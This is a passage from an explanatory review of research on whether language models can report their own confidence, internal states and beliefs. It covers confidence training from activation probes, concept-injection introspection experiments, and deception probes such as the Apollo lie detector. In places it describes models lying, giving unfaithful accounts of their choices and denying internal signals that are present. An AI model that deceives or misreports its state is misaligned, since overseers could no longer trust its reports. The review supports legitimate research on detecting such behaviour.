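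Changing only the numbers can produce nonsense, such as "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35. To avoid this, Xi and colleagues go through the 20 responses to each question, starting with the one whose reading is closest to the question's average. They reject any with several or conflicting confidence numbers. Another language model, Gemma 4 31B, rates how well the tone of each remaining response fits its confidence score, and they add the first to get 5 out of 5 to the training set. This leaves about 15,000 responses for Qwen, of which they use 10,000.

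Finally, they take the base version of the same model, from before its developers turned it into an assistant, and fine-tune it to reproduce these responses. For Qwen, they give the tokens of the final score three times the normal weight so that the long reasoning doesn't outweigh them. The finished model states its confidence in ordinary text and needs no probe.

The table gives the results for Qwen. The last two columns average the three datasets that were not used in training.

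| Source of stated confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Fine-tuned with its own scores unchanged | 0.159 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Fine-tuned on observed accuracy | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 |
| Probe-SD | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Probe-SD, question-level | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

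Almost all of the improvement in calibration came from changing the scores, since the same fine-tuning with the original scores did little. The smaller Ministral-3-8B also improved, with ECE falling from 0.247 to 0.029 on TriviaQA and from 0.634 to 0.140 on the other datasets. The question-level variant gives each response the average probe reading over all 20 responses to the same question. This averaging is useful because the probe predicts which questions the model can answer much better than it predicts which of the model's answers is right. The variant further lowered Ministral's ECE on the other datasets, to 0.089.

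The fine-tuned model's calibration doesn't fully match that of the probe, whose readings of the original Qwen had an average ECE of 0.062 on the other datasets. The model also learned the probe's overconfidence in consistent errors. On multiple-choice questions where the Probe-SD model gave the same wrong answer whatever the order of the options, it stated 69% confidence on average, close to the probe's 67% for the original Qwen.

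ConfTuner, the strongest challenge to Probe-SD among the methods compared, trains a model's final confidence score directly on whether its answers are right, using a form of the Brier score and no probe. In a single run, it was almost as well calibrated as Probe-SD on unfamiliar datasets and ranked answers better. An activation probe is therefore not essential for good calibration, at least on questions with known answers. ConfTuner's main weakness was that when the reasoning also mentioned a confidence number, the final score differed from it by more than 20 points 28% of the time, compared with 0.1% for Probe-SD. In one typical case, the reasoning ended at "maybe around 60%" but the final score was 20.

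Xi and colleagues also tried a reward like the one in RLCR. Qwen's average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93% throughout 437 training steps. They tuned this setup only lightly, so the result is weak evidence of how well such rewards can work.

### Why a less accurate label can teach better

The model trained on observed accuracy, the share of the 20 responses that were right, was much worse calibrated than the model trained on the average probe reading. This was despite observed accuracy being the better estimate of how often the model gets a question right. Using ten responses per question, its typical error was 0.08, compared with 0.19 for the average probe reading.

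To find out why, Xi and colleagues made two hybrid sets of labels. One ranked responses by observed accuracy but took its values from the probe's readings. The model trained on it had an ECE of 0.233 on unfamiliar datasets, no better than a model trained on observed accuracy alone. The other set ranked responses by probe reading but used the observed-accuracy values, and training on it brought ECE down to 0.145. So the probe's advantage came mostly from how it ranked the responses.

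One proposed explanation is that a model can learn the probe's ranking because the ranking comes from the model's own activations. Suppose two questions produce very similar activations, but the model gets one right 90% of the time and the other 10%. Training the model to state 90 and 10 teaches it to memorise the two questions, which doesn't help with a third. A probe might give both about 50, which the model can learn to report whenever its activations are similar.

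Two results fit this explanation. First, models trained on the probe's ranking reproduced their training labels more closely. Second, the second hybrid had a better Brier score than observed accuracy, and 92% of that advantage came from questions the models almost never got right. On those questions, the average stated confidence was 29% for the model trained on observed accuracy and 18% for the hybrid. But the researchers did not check the explanation's assumption that the base model being trained shares the relevant activations with the assistant model the probe had read.

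*Future Confidence Distillation* found a similar benefit from using a probe as a teacher, though it trained another probe and left the model's stated confidence unchanged. One probe reads the activations after the model has answered and produces a score t. A second reads the activations before the model answers and learns to predict that score, ĉ, by minimising:

loss = sum over questions of (ĉ − t)²

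A probe trained on right and wrong answers predicted, before the model answered, whether it would get factual questions right, with an average AUROC of 0.696 across five open models. Training this probe to learn from the later probe raised its AUROC to 0.731, compared with 0.756 for the later probe itself. The gain on mathematics was smaller, from 0.634 to 0.652. A system could use these forecasts to decide whether to look something up before generating an answer. But the forecasts transferred poorly between subjects, for example from factual recall to mathematics.

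### A failed attempt at training

The choice of examples can matter as much as the choice of label. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tested this kind of training on Gemma 3 4B under a preregistered plan that set the method and stopping conditions before any evaluation. The labels came from repeated sampling, not a probe. The label was 5% if none of ten sampled answers was right and 95% if all ten were.

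The plan limited training to questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers. This left 1,107 of 2,000 questions, nearly all with labels close to 95%, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence. After training, its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and it still stated near-maximum confidence almost every time. The plan called for stopping after such a result. A probe on the activations had an AUROC of 0.805, so the activations were not the cause of the failure.

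A second attempt, which was not preregistered, used all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.501 in a control run that shuffled the labels among the questions, so the gain did not come from practice with the format. But the model had learned to state almost nothing except 5% or 95%. It was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%, so it ranked answers fairly well, but its stated confidence was about 17 points off at each end. Accuracy fell again, to 49.7%. The result comes from one small model and a single training run.

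The same problem could affect Probe-SD, whose coherence filter also removes examples unevenly. For Ministral, only about 19% of responses with probe readings below 20% passed the filter, because its uncertain reasoning often contained several conflicting scores. Xi and colleagues had to rebalance the remaining data.

*Making LLMs Say What They Know*, a later paper by the Gemma study's author, uses probe readings as training labels and covers eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In models of up to 32 billion parameters, stated confidence recovered 91–115% of the probe's ability to separate right from wrong answers. At 70 billion parameters, a two-stage version of the training closed only 66% of the gap, and the improvement appeared in the probabilities of the confidence tokens, not in the number the model wrote.

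### A new habit or better self-knowledge?

Probe-SD takes its labels from activations, but the fine-tuning rewards a model only for reproducing text. The model could therefore learn a habit, such as stating 35% confidence when asked about canal dates.

The Qwen model that Xi and colleagues trained only on trivia also ranked its own solutions to MATH-500 problems well, with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.72 for the model fine-tuned with unchanged scores. A simple habit of associating trivia topics with numbers could not have produced this gain. However, the model might have learned to respond to visible signs in its own reasoning, such as length or hesitation, rather than to an internal estimate.

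*LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition When Trained to Predict Their Own Accuracy* (2026) reports that the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73 across its models and datasets. That comparison overstates the effect of training, because the untrained models stated their confidence in words while a linear probe read it from the trained ones. The paper also analyzes which signals the trained confidence follows, and how this depends on the similarity between test questions and training questions. This analysis is more useful, because a habit learned in training should work best on familiar kinds of question.

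Another useful control would be to train the model on probe readings from a different model that knows different things. If this worked as well as training on its own readings, even on questions that only one of the two models could answer, the model would mostly be learning how hard questions are in general. If its own readings worked better, that would favour self-knowledge as the explanation.

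The probe that supplied the training labels is no longer an independent check, whatever the model has learned. Before training, a stated confidence of 90% and a reading of 35% would give a developer reason to investigate. After training, the two numbers should agree because the training made them agree. With an answer like York, both could be about 66%, and their agreement would seem to confirm a mistake the model had learned from the probe's labels. An answer key still provides an independent test of calibration, so the improvements in ECE are real. To check whether the model reports its internal state, a developer needs a different measure, preferably one based on different labels, such as a probe trained to predict when the model will abstain. A new probe trained on the same answer key could easily share the old one's errors.

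Researchers also know little about what this training does to the internal signal. Xi and colleagues used their probe only on the original model's answers and did not read the trained models' activations. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) compared Llama-3-8B before and after a different kind of calibration training. The training mainly sharpened the late step that turns activations into a stated confidence, and the results were consistent with the underlying arrangement of the activations staying intact. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one small model. Developers should still check each time they train a model, because *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that during ordinary fine-tuning, its measure of a confidence score's quality could drop by as much as 0.29 after one more pass through the training data.

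To measure directly how fine-tuning affects the internal signal, one could train fresh probes on the activations from before and after it, and test them on the same new questions. The model that Xi and colleagues fine-tuned with unchanged scores would be a suitable control. If a fresh probe ranked answers better in the Probe-SD model than in the control, the training would have improved the internal signal, and if it ranked them worse, degraded it. If the two were equal, only the expression of confidence would have improved. Running the old probe on the new activations would also show whether the signal had moved to a different direction.

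Even a sharper signal would not show that the model uses it when stating its confidence. In a relevant experiment from *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, replacing activations at the position where the model states its confidence strongly affected the confidence signal and left 83% of answers unchanged. The same replacement in the middle of the question did no better than chance.

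## Testing whether a report is caused by the state it describes

A self-report can be true even if it doesn't depend on the state it describes. Chatbots correctly describe themselves as transformer-based language models because their developers trained them to, not because they have inspected their own architecture. A stated confidence can likewise match a probe's reading by coincidence. A report is grounded if it would change if the state changed. To test this, researchers have to change the state without changing the text the model reads.

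Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models, in work first published in October 2025. Lindsey requires a report to meet four criteria before it counts as introspective:

- Accuracy: the report describes the internal state correctly.
- Grounding: the report depends causally on that state.
- Internality: the influence doesn't pass through text the model has already written. A model that writes three sentences about oceans and then infers that someone is steering it towards oceans fails this test, because any reader could infer the same.
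- Metacognitive representation: the model internally registers a fact about its state, and the report comes from that, not straight from the state.

The last criterion is the hardest to test. Suppose researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while steering it to say "love". It may begin with "I am thinking about", as almost any reply would, and then write "love" because steering has made that word likely. The report is accurate and grounded, but the model could have produced it without detecting what it was thinking about. Experiments that steer stated confidence have the same problem, since the added vector may only make a high or low number more likely to come next.

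Lindsey's partial solution is to ask the model a question that naming the injected concept wouldn't answer, such as whether it detects an unexpected thought. Injecting "love" does not by itself make the model say "yes". Lindsey accepts that this gives only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

### Injecting a concept

To get a vector for a concept such as dust, Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words:

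concept vector = activations for this word − average activations for other words

Lindsey told the model in the prompt that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He added the vector, scaled to a chosen strength, to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent, answered yes before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order matters because a model that has already written "dust" for no reason could work out from its own text that something was wrong.

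Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model tested, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer. That layer was about two thirds of the way through the network. Claude Opus 4 did about as well, and the other models did worse. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models claimed to detect one. The models that had only been pretrained raised false alarms fairly often and showed no net ability to detect injections. Some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals also raised many false alarms.

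Most trials failed. The model often failed to report weak injections, while very strong ones produced garbled text or replies dominated by the injected concept. In one trial, the injection changed the text without producing a correct report. Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Lindsey also tested other explanations for the successes. The vectors did not make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose normal answer is no, which suggests that they did not simply bias it toward yes. The model might also have said yes because that let it talk about the concept. Lindsey therefore reworded the prompt so that a model that detected nothing could still name any concept, and Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections. Random vectors had to be much stronger than concept vectors to have any effect,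 and even then the model detected only 9 of 100.

These checks cover only whether the model detected an injection and named the concept correctly. The experiment can't confirm other details, such as Opus 4.1's descriptions of some injections as "overly intense" or as standing out unnaturally. The result also depended on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had detected the concept.

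### Words put into the model's mouth

In another experiment, Lindsey asked a model which word came to mind as it read a sentence, then replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually said it was an accident.

Lindsey then injected the "bread" vector while the model was reading the sentence, before the forced word appeared. Opus 4.1 accepted the word as its own more often and made up a reason for having thought of it. Injecting the vector only after the forced word did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its activations from before the word, not only on whether the word suited the sentence.

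This experiment is closer to ordinary use than the first, because nobody had told the model about injected thoughts. It also shows that a grounded report can be wrong about what happened. Researchers had altered the activations the model relied on, so it claimed to have chosen "bread", a word it had not written. The most effective layer was also different, slightly over halfway through the network, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms rather than one general capacity for self-inspection.

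### Detecting a change without identifying it

Outside researchers can't inject vectors into Claude, so they have repeated the experiment on models with public weights. Lederman and Mahowald did this with 821 concepts. According to 商傳媒's *AI 模型察覺研究者植入概念 科學界探究「自我反思」能力* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7%, with no false alarms from either.

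These rates are not comparable with Lindsey's 20%, which also required the model to name the concept. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that detecting an injection and naming it are separate processes. A steered model tends to mention the concept whatever the question, so after saying yes, it may name the right concept without having identified it. The separation between detecting and naming could also explain the seemingly contradictory result in the forum post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, which describes a search over layers and strengths that found no case meeting Lindsey's full definition.

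Smaller models may be worse even at detection than they appear. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) found that some of Llama 3.1 8B's apparent success came from a general shift towards answering "yes". *Introspection or entropy?*, another critique based on open models, checks for the same shift by comparing the introspective question with unrelated factual ones. It accepts that the models' reports meet the criteria of accuracy and grounding, but not that they meet the other two.

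*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raised a broader objection. In Lindsey's experiment, the model's activations were unusual on exactly the trials where someone had altered them, so a model that could detect only that something was unusual would score the same as one that could detect tampering.

To separate the two, the researchers added trials with a strange prompt but no injection. The prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some correct detections and very few false alarms, but they often classified the new trials as injections too. The researchers then let the models choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and no manipulation. Llama performed near chance and strongly favored "injection", while Qwen mostly chose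 "no manipulation". Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result but failed the three-way test.

This limits what the reports show, but it doesn't prove them ungrounded. The obsession prompt also changes a model's activations, so a model could correctly detect an unusual state and be wrong about where it came from. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a system could monitor its own states without knowing their source. Their main point is that a model can succeed without monitoring its states. A system could use a simple rule to print "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector exceeded a certain length, and its reports would be accurate and grounded. Such a rule might still help a developer verify reports, but it wouldn't show whether the model can report its beliefs or reasons.

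### Labels that the text gives away

Ji-An and colleagues tested introspection without altering the model's activations. They had Llama 3.1 8B read short sentences about moral and immoral acts, picked a direction in its activations, and labelled each sentence by how far the model's activations for it lay along that direction. They then showed the model some labelled sentences and asked it to label new ones. Because the labels came from the model's activations, above-chance accuracy seemed to show that the model had access to them.

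Singh and colleagues found that a linear classifier that saw only the input vectors, before any layer had processed them, predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. The sentences themselves contained the information needed to predict the labels, which is a simpler explanation of the model's accuracy than introspection.

The same problem appeared in a study of how models resolve conflicts between a remembered fact and a false statement in the prompt. The task was to predict which of three groups a case fell into, based on the strength of each belief in the activations. Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B got 42% to 54% right. A classifier given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", got 50% to 57% right.

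Singh and colleagues also built labels from an arbitrary direction unrelated to the sentences' meaning, and the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always guessing the more common label. This is weaker evidence against introspection, because a model might have access to meaningful directions in its activations but not to arbitrary ones. But the classifiers are enough to undermine the original claim.

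### Signals that don't reach the answer

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) found that eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters did no better than guessing at detecting changes to their own computation. While a model worked on ordinary benchmark questions, Ferrara altered part of its computation, for example by zeroing or rescaling some activations, and asked whether anything had changed. The models' answers distinguished altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of about 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs, where 0.5 is chance.

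The activations did contain the information. In the two models Ferrara studied most closely, a linear probe detected the interventions with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. Ferrara also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to report such changes, using 400 directions. When tested on directions not used in training, the fine-tuned model correctly classified all 100 altered and 100 unaltered runs. Without this fine-tuning, the model gave the same answer every time, but its stated confidence in that answer tended to be lower in altered runs. This confidence separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

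The null result is narrower than the number of trials suggests. All 11,216 pairs come from two models with about 7 billion parameters each, and the test of the full set used only two questions from each benchmark. A model that always gives the same answer will also score exactly 0.5, however many trials there are. Ferrara's interventions did not add a meaningful concept to the activations, and Lindsey had found that meaningless changes were much harder for Claude to detect.

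The wording of the question may matter as much as the model. *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) studied a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model denied that concepts had been injected into its earlier context, but its residual stream contained a clear detection signal that weakened in the last layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection in AI might work, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms increased by only 0.6%. The model also became better at identifying which of nine concepts had been injected, and the information recovered rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification would yield about 3.2 bits if the concepts were equally common, so the model was still far from reliable.

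A model can therefore deny a signal that is present because the prompt or its training suppressed the report. Developers could train models to report such signals, as Ferrara did, but the skill may not carry over to other self-reports. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained a small model to detect injected concepts 100% of the time and name them 84% of the time. Training it only to detect the concepts gave it little ability to name them, and neither kind of training much improved its ability to control concepts in its own activations.

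### Pointing to the change

A general tendency to say yes can't explain success on a task where the model has to locate the change. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, gave three models a prompt with ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them, or nowhere. The model had to answer with the label of the altered position or "none". The researchers scored the first token of the answer, so the model had no text of its own to draw on, and they didn't need a judge.

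| Model | Correct position after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. Random vectors of the same size produced accuracy below that, so the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the result. The scores overstate how well the models would handle an arbitrary concept, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in preliminary tests. The scores are also averages over six ways of labelling the positions, and performance varied between them. With digits in a shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" on only 13% of the trials without an injection.

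The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible by replacing selected heads' outputs with those from another run. In each model, a group of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported a position at all, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer influenced which position it reported. The researchers also combined gate-head outputs from an injection at one position with router-head outputs from an injection at another. The models then named the router heads' position 38% to 40% of the time and the gate heads' position 3% to 5% of the time.

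Concepts that the models located more accurately produced only slightly larger changes in the gate heads' inputs. These changes were 1.08 to 1.22 times as large on the main measure of size, while the measure of how strongly the heads responded to them was 1.20 to 1.80 times as large. Whether a model reports a change therefore seems to depend partly on how strongly its existing components respond to it.

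This is strong evidence of grounding, because the researchers identified parts of the path from the altered activation to the answer and could redirect it. They also reject the idea that anomaly detection is an alternative to introspection, and count it as introspection if the report is grounded and internal and doesn't directly translate the state into words. That is a reasonable use of Lindsey's criteria, but it doesn't fully answer Singh and colleagues, who want evidence that the model represents its own state as such. Router heads that detect an odd activation might work much like heads that detect an odd word in a sentence.

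### What the injection experiments establish

In *LLM Introspection* (4 December 2026), Shiller reviews a year of this research and reruns the existing experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that explanations that don't involve introspection can account for much of the apparent evidence for it. One complication is that models often deny having mental states because of their self-conception as AIs, which affects their answers to questions about injected thoughts. Outside researchers can't test the models most likely to be able to introspect, so Shiller thinks the companies that own those models should have to show that they differ from open ones.

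The experiments still support the claim that, in some models, changing the activations changes what the model says about itself before its own text could reveal the change. A general bias towards "yes" does not explain all of these cases. There is weaker evidence that models can identify what changed, and little evidence that they monitor their states in any richer sense. The 20% success rate for Claude Opus 4.1 may not apply to Anthropic's current models, which are well ahead of it.

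A success rate like that makes a denial almost uninformative. Suppose a model reports 20% of injections and never raises a false alarm, and researchers inject a concept in half of all trials. A "yes" would prove that there had been an injection. A "no" would lower the chance of one only from 50% to 44%, because the model also says no to most injections. A developer could therefore use a report of something unusual as a reason to investigate, but could not rely on a denial to rule out a problem.

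None of these experiments tested whether models report their confidence, beliefs or reasons correctly under normal conditions. An injected concept is an artificial state that never occurs in training, and a model that can detect it may still be unable to report the state behind an ordinary answer.

### Comparing how a model chooses with how it explains

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, tested reports about something a model had learned. They gave each of 100 fictitious characters random preferences about a type of object. Gregor Samsa, for example, had preferences about washing machines, with a weight from −100 to 100 on each of five attributes such as noise and price. A character's score for an object is:

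U = sum over attributes of weight × (value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

Suppose there are only two attributes, and Samsa's weights are −100 for noise and +40 for capacity. A machine at 20% of the noise range and 50% of the capacity range scores −20 + 20 = 0. A louder, larger machine at 60% of the noise range and 100% of the capacity range scores −60 + 40 = −20, so Samsa should choose the quieter one.

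The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to make such choices between two objects. The training data contained the correct choices but never the weights, and the weights were random, so the model couldn't guess them from common sense. The team then worked out which weights best explained the model's choices. In separate conversations, they asked it how heavily it weighed each attribute. This gave two scores:

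decision score = correlation between the weights behind its choices and the assigned weights

faithfulness = correlation between the weights behind its choices and the weights it reports

The model learned to make the choices before it could describe them accurately. After 1,000 training steps, its decision score was 0.82 but its faithfulness was only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, its decision score was 0.92 and its faithfulness was 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report its weights.

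This delay gave the team two versions of a model that made similar choices, but only one could explain them. To find out where each version stored the preferences, they removed the fine-tuned changes one layer after another. The version that could explain its choices responded to the removal five or six layers earlier than the other. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for the layers that produce explanations to use it.

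Training all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B did not make its reports faithful. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made them much more faithful. When only later layers were trained, faithfulness stayed near zero or became negative, so the improvement didn't come simply from training fewer layers.

The delay was much shorter when Qwen3-32B reasoned before reporting, and its reports stayed fairly faithful throughout training. It might have generated some hypothetical choices and inferred the weights from them, which could produce an accurate report without direct access to the weights. The researchers did not examine how it arrived at its reports.

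### Judging a report without reading it

If a report and a choice come from the same learned preference, they should rely on some of the same parts of the model. To test this, Atkinson and colleagues took the versions from steps 1,000 and 3,000 and trained a small set of additional weights on each, using a new character. This produced 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair had the same character and training data, and both chose well, but only one reported its preferences faithfully.

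The team gradually switched on the additional weights and estimated how much each component contributed to the resulting change in output. They did this once for choices and once for reports, then compared the two lists of contributions:

attribution similarity = cosine similarity between contributions to choices and contributions to reports

The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. The contributions to reports peaked at layer 38 in both groups. The contributions to choices peaked at layer 38 in the faithful models and at layer 49 in the unfaithful ones.

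These scores are estimates, so the researchers also tested the components directly. They ranked the additional weight matrices by importance on one task, switched on only the highest-ranked ones, and measured how much of the effect on the other task returned. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share of the effect. This supports the idea that their choices and reports share a cause.

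The similarity score doesn't depend on whether the reported numbers are right or whether anyone can read them, so it could be calculated even if a model reported its preferences in an unknown code. In principle, this could help with claims that nobody can check, such as a model's account of why it preferred one long plan to another.

The method can't yet tell reliably whether a single model is faithful. The scores varied a lot, with standard deviations of 0.26 in the faithful group and 0.10 in the unfaithful one. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen faithful model would score higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one about 82% of the time. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a faithful model with a low score might be giving the right explanation by an unrelated route, but the score might also be noisy.

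The gap in scores between the groups might reflect some other effect of longer training, because every faithful model came from the later version and every unfaithful one from the earlier version. A test within the earlier version avoids this problem, since that version explained some of its 100 characters better than others. In that test, the correlation between similarity and faithfulness was only 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.38), so similarity accounted for about 4% of the variation in faithfulness. This is a much weaker relationship than the comparison between groups suggested.

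The setting is also narrow, because the preferences belong to invented characters, combine five numbers in a simple sum, and are stored in weights that the researchers added. A model might report these preferences as it reports any other fact it has learned, without monitoring its decision as it makes it. The faithful version of Gemma 4 31B again stored preferences in earlier layers, but its reports did not lag behind its choices in the same way. Nobody has shown that the similarity score works for a preference that a model acquired in ordinary training.

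### When the question changes the state

Even a grounded report may describe a state that the question has altered. *Don't Ask* tested this in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, which held 100 conversations of ten turns each. After every turn, the researchers asked the model to rate its happiness, interest, focus or impulsiveness from 0 to 9. They compared the ratings with probe readings of the same states, taken from activations before and after the question.

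Steering a model along a probe's direction moved the corresponding rating the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. Ratings under steering in opposite directions differed by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average, depending on the state. The ratings therefore depend on something in the activations, and many of them look grounded when tested by changing the state and observing the report.

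The models' ratings were still poor measures of their state before the question. Over the conversations, the probe readings for happiness, interest and focus fell on average while the models' ratings rose. Where a rating had a significant positive association with the probe, the reading taken before the question explained an average of only 2.0% of the rating's variation, compared with 13.6% for the reading taken after it.

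Asking the model to rate its feelings shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with its reading after the user's actual next message. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as much, so the effect wasn't specific to questions about feelings. The probe's reading matched the rating more closely after the question, but this may be partly because the probe was detecting the number the model was about to write.

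The ratings were not very specific. A rating was more closely associated with its own probe than with any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and random matching would produce about 8. A finer comparison found a slightly stronger association with the right probe. The models' ratings of themselves were also associated almost as strongly with their ratings of the user as with their ratings of "the assistant". In the two smallest Llama models, the researchers steered along 20 random directions for comparison, and only 4 of the 8 effects of the real probes were larger than all the random ones.

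Larger models' ratings did not match the earlier state more closely, nor were they more specific to the right probe. But even the largest models were fairly small, and the researchers ran the models at reduced numerical precision, which may have affected both the ratings and the probes. The probes might also measure the emotion a reply expresses rather than a separate internal state.

The study covered feelings, not confidence, but the timing problem could affect both. If a developer reads the activations only after asking "how sure are you?", a probe's reading may match the stated confidence because the question produced the state that both reflect. Reading the activations before the question as well would show whether the stated confidence matches the model's state when it gave the date.

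## Checking whether a model believes what it says

When a model wrongly gives 1859 as the year the Suez Canal opened, it may believe that date, or it may have the right one and give 1859 anyway. A confidence probe, which estimates how likely the answer is to be right, can read low in both cases. To tell a mistake from a lie, researchers also need to know what the model believes.

Researchers who build lie detectors commonly define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, adopts this definition, which is broader than everyday usage because it doesn't require an intention to deceive. It also requires the model to know, in the same conversation, that the statement is false. Giving the right answer in another conversation isn't enough, because a different prompt may leave the model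 with a different belief. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. The fine-tuning may instead have changed its belief or taught it to produce the sentence as a reflex.

### What would show that a model has a belief

Economists find out what people believe by offering them bets. Someone who would rather have a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that this doesn't work on a language model, which can't receive the dollar and may not care about it. A model's only behaviour is text, and anything in the prompt can influence that text. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, by the same two philosophers, argues that even a clever prompt can't get around this and reveal what the model thinks.

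Researchers have one advantage over psychologists because they can record and change every activation in a model and restart it from the same state as often as they like. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model for a representation of truth, meaning a mechanism that marks a sentence as true, false or likely to some degree, and that the model uses to determine what it writes.

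Some sceptics think that a system trained only to predict the next word can't have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for their ability to reproduce, and in the process humans came to track the truth about some things. A model might likewise track the truth because this helps it predict text. They accept that a model might not track the truth, in which case talk of its beliefs would probably not be very useful.

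They propose four criteria for a belief-like representation, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the representation mostly marks true sentences as true, at least on subjects the model knows about.
- Coherence: its marks fit together. If it gives 90% to "The Suez Canal opened in 1869", it should give about 10% to the denial.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across subjects, so that a probe fitted on geography also works on medicine.
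- Use: the model relies on it when deciding what to write.

Researchers can test the first three by comparing a probe's readings on different sentences. To test for use, they need an experiment that changes the representation, because a probe may detect something that has no effect on the text the model writes.

### A truth signal that hardly affects the answer

In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) ran such an experiment on models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. When the models took on the persona of a European scholar living in 1500, they affirmed between 41% and 89% of a set of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth probes' readings for these falsehoods also shifted towards "true". These results are consistent with the persona having changed what the models believed,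 and with their answers following from the new beliefs, but they don't establish either.

Ghosh then removed from the models' activations the directions that the probes read. If the answers depended on those directions, the models should have stopped affirming most of the falsehoods, but the persona's effect shrank by only 0% to 13%. Another probe, which read the activations at the position of the answer, correlated with the models' answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. The answers apparently came from some other change that the persona made to the activations.

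Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less sure of the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. Removing a direction can't rule out that a model stores the same information elsewhere or in a form a linear probe can't read. So the models may use a representation of truth, but the probes don't seem to have found it.

This is a problem for a lie detector that compares a model's statements with a truth probe's readings. Under the persona, the statement and the reading agree, so the detector would label the falsehood honest even though the statement would not be grounded in the reading.

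### How lie detectors work

Researchers train a deception probe to detect lying rather than whether a statement is true, usually on pairs of honest and dishonest examples. In one pair from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026), the user tells the model to provide accurate information in one example and inaccurate information in the other. The reply in both is that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal. The probe is trained only on the activations from the reply, where the wording is the same, so it has to learn what the instruction changed inside the model.

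Because both examples use the same words, the "dishonest" one is also a true statement. The probe learns how a model's activations look when someone has told the model to deceive. Researchers hope that the activations look similar when a model deceives without being told to.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built a well-known probe of this kind, often called the Apollo probe after their organisation, Apollo Research. It scores each token of a reply, averages the scores, and flags the reply as deceptive if the average is above a cut-off. They aimed to set the cut-off so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary chat replies. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at that rate of false alarms.

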